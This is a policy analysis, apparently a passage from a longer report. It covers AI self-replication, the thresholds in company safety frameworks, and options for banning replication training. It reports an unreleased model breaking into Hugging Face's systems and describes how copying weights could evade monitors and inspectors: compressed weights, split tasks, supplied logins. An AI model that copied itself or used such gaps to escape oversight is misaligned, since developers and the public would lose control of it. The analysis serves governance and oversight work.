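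Defining "copy" would settle most of the doubtful cases. If a copy means an additional running set of weights, none of these texts covers an ordinary subagent, and nobody has to decide whether a default setting counts as approval. But the same definition would exempt an agent that carries only its instructions and notes from one vendor's model to another's.

### Company policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on severe risks set thresholds for what a model can do. Starting a subagent therefore matters under these policies only as evidence of what the model can do, whether or not the user approved it.

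Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a model reached ASL-3 if it showed certain precursors of autonomous replication, as a commenter recalls in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. ASL-3 called for stricter safeguards. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more evaluation and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the policy wouldn't automatically require those safeguards.

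The commenter complained that Anthropic hadn't explained the change, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does so briefly. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that abilities at that level didn't require ASL-3. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points to another change in 2024. The first policy covered containment, which includes stopping a model from taking its own weights, while the new one covered only security. The analysis adds that the old policy hardly required such containment at ASL-3 anyway.

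Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current. None of its four thresholds is for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. The last might cover a model that could copy itself, but only if the model could plausibly also carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than before. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

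OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked replication as part of a category called model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a new group called Research Categories, for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. A tracked danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and tests for the research categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replied that a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" was doomed, particularly for autonomous replication.

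In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) describes as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, placing its Astra model at the critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A model that spreads by breaking into computers needs some of the same ability, so the cybersecurity category indirectly covers part of replication. A model that copied itself onto rented servers could stay below the critical threshold.

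OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California law and the EU code. Its three tiers for loss of control depend on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. None of the tiers mentions copying, although one example in the top tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes most of the tier system as exploratory.

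### Did the companies relax their rules as models improved?

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, an article about Palisade's results, claims that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their policies during the twelve months in which Claude's success rate rose. Both companies did downgrade replication, but earlier than the article claims. Anthropic replaced its threshold in October 2024 and OpenAI made its change in April 2025, both before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%.

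Only Anthropic's 2026 rewrite falls within the twelve months. According to the article, replication stopped being an ASL-3 threshold with this rewrite, but Anthropic had removed that threshold 16 months earlier. The article also estimates a success rate of about 40% for late 2025, but Palisade measured 16% for Opus 4.5. It claims that the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically address self-replication, but recital 110 does.

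The correct dates rule out the "near-perfect lockstep" the article describes, but they support the criticism that the companies downgraded replication when their models were still poor at it. Even after Palisade published its results in May 2026, neither Anthropic's July policy nor the framework OpenAI applied to Astra in September restored a dedicated trigger.

### Four ways to ban training for self-replication

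A legislature could also ban training a model to replicate itself. It could define the offence by the developer's purpose, the training tasks, the model's measured ability or the deployed system's behaviour. Two hypothetical training runs show how these definitions differ.

The delegation run follows Moonshot's method, in which the orchestrator earns rewards for starting subagents and completing the task. The copying run takes place on a closed network, where the model has its own weights and the logins for five other machines. It earns a point for each machine on which a new copy of it answers a test question.

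| Rule | Delegation run | Copying run | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** no training intended to make a model replicate | Allowed | Banned, if an inspector can prove the intention | Plans, messages, interviews |
| **Tasks:** no reward for installing a model's weights on another machine | Allowed | Banned | Task files, scoring code, logs |
| **Ability:** no training that produces a model able to pass a replication test | Allowed, unless the model passes | Banned, if the model passes | Tests of the model |
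| **Behaviour:** no deployed system may copy its weights without authorisation | Allowed | Allowed | Product settings, access records, network traffic |

A purpose rule would rarely affect commercial products, since vendors train models to delegate so that they finish work better or faster. But developers could easily evade it. The developer of the copying run could describe the run as training in server administration, which might even be true, since an owner like Kimi's needs agents that can set up a second server. The rule would also prohibit a security laboratory from openly training a replicating model to test defences, while allowing a developer's model to learn to replicate through general training in coding and security. Opus 4.6 probably acquired most of its skill that way.

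A task rule doesn't require an inspector to prove anyone's motive, but it has to be worded carefully. A ban on rewarding a model for "creating copies of itself" could cover the delegation run, because Moonshot's reward includes a term for starting subagents. Moonshot could answer that its subagents aren't copies because they run on smaller models or an earlier version of Kimi. A ban that refers to weights avoids that argument, but it has to specify whose weights count. If it covers only the model's own weights, a developer can still train the model to install a different one, which teaches nearly the same skill. If it covers any model's weights, it also bans training agents to set up model servers, a routine job at companies that run their own models.

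Both versions would miss a developer who split the process into separate sets of ordinary tasks, which could include moving large files, installing inference software, and keeping services running. The model would still have to combine the steps, but Anthropic's test with GLM-5.2 showed that a strong model can do so on easy targets.

An ability rule would cover that case, because it applies however the model learned to replicate. It would also cover coding products that nobody had trained to replicate. If the limit were 50% on Palisade's test, Opus 4.6 would have been illegal and Opus 4.5 legal, although Anthropic sold both for much the same work. Some results near the limit would depend on chance. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score at least 50% in almost a third of 40-run tests.

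A low score would be harder to rely on than a high one, because a model may refuse the task or hide its ability. It may also do better with a better harness or prompt, which is partly why OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. This uncertainty is a problem for the approach described in Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025), which would require developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a red line. Few developers of strong coding models could prove that their model can't replicate. Inspectors would also have to test saved versions during training, because otherwise the ban would take effect only once the model existed.

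The behaviour rule resembles a World Economic Forum (2025) proposal that gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of something AI systems should never do. If a copy means a set of weights and the machine's owner can authorise the copy, subagents, cloud sessions and Kimi's second server all remain legal. Without the exception for authorised copies, the second server would be illegal. If new conversations counted as copies, the rule could also cover Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw whenever their models delegated without approval.

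The behaviour rule does not prevent training, though. A developer could finish the copying run and keep the model for internal use, where it might still cause harm. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased at the time. If the developer published the weights instead, nobody could inspect every system that used them.

### What an inspector could see

Logs from the delegation run would record calls to a subagent tool, written briefs, short reports, and inference only on servers the developer had set up. Logs from the copying run would record a transfer of many gigabytes to a new machine, an inference program starting there, and a reply to the test question.

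Large transfers alone would be weak evidence that a model had moved its own weights, since Moonshot's delegation tasks include mass downloads. An inspector could compare the checksums (short strings computed from a file's contents) of the transferred files and the model's saved weights. A match would show that the model had moved its own weights. Compressing the weights first would change the checksum, so the inspector would also need to read the scoring code.

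Developers already collect some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. Coverage was narrower before, and Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

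A system might raise no alarm while copying itself if its developer asked for the copies and supplied the logins. OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An inspector who saw only the alerts could therefore miss the copying.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This isolation makes it harder for a model to escape during training, but a model can still learn to copy itself on a closed network.

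Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers its risk reports almost in full but doesn't commit to sharing the logs. It guarantees an external review only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. An inspector enforcing a task rule would need much wider access, including the task files and scoring code for every large training run.

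Even with that access, the inspector could find that the copying run used the same tasks as a course in server administration. Legislators could narrow the rule to cover only rewards for installing weights on machines that the model has to break into. That would let companies train agents to manage their own model servers, but it would also make the copying run legal, because the developer supplies the logins. The developer could then teach the model to break into machines in a separate run, as ordinary security training.
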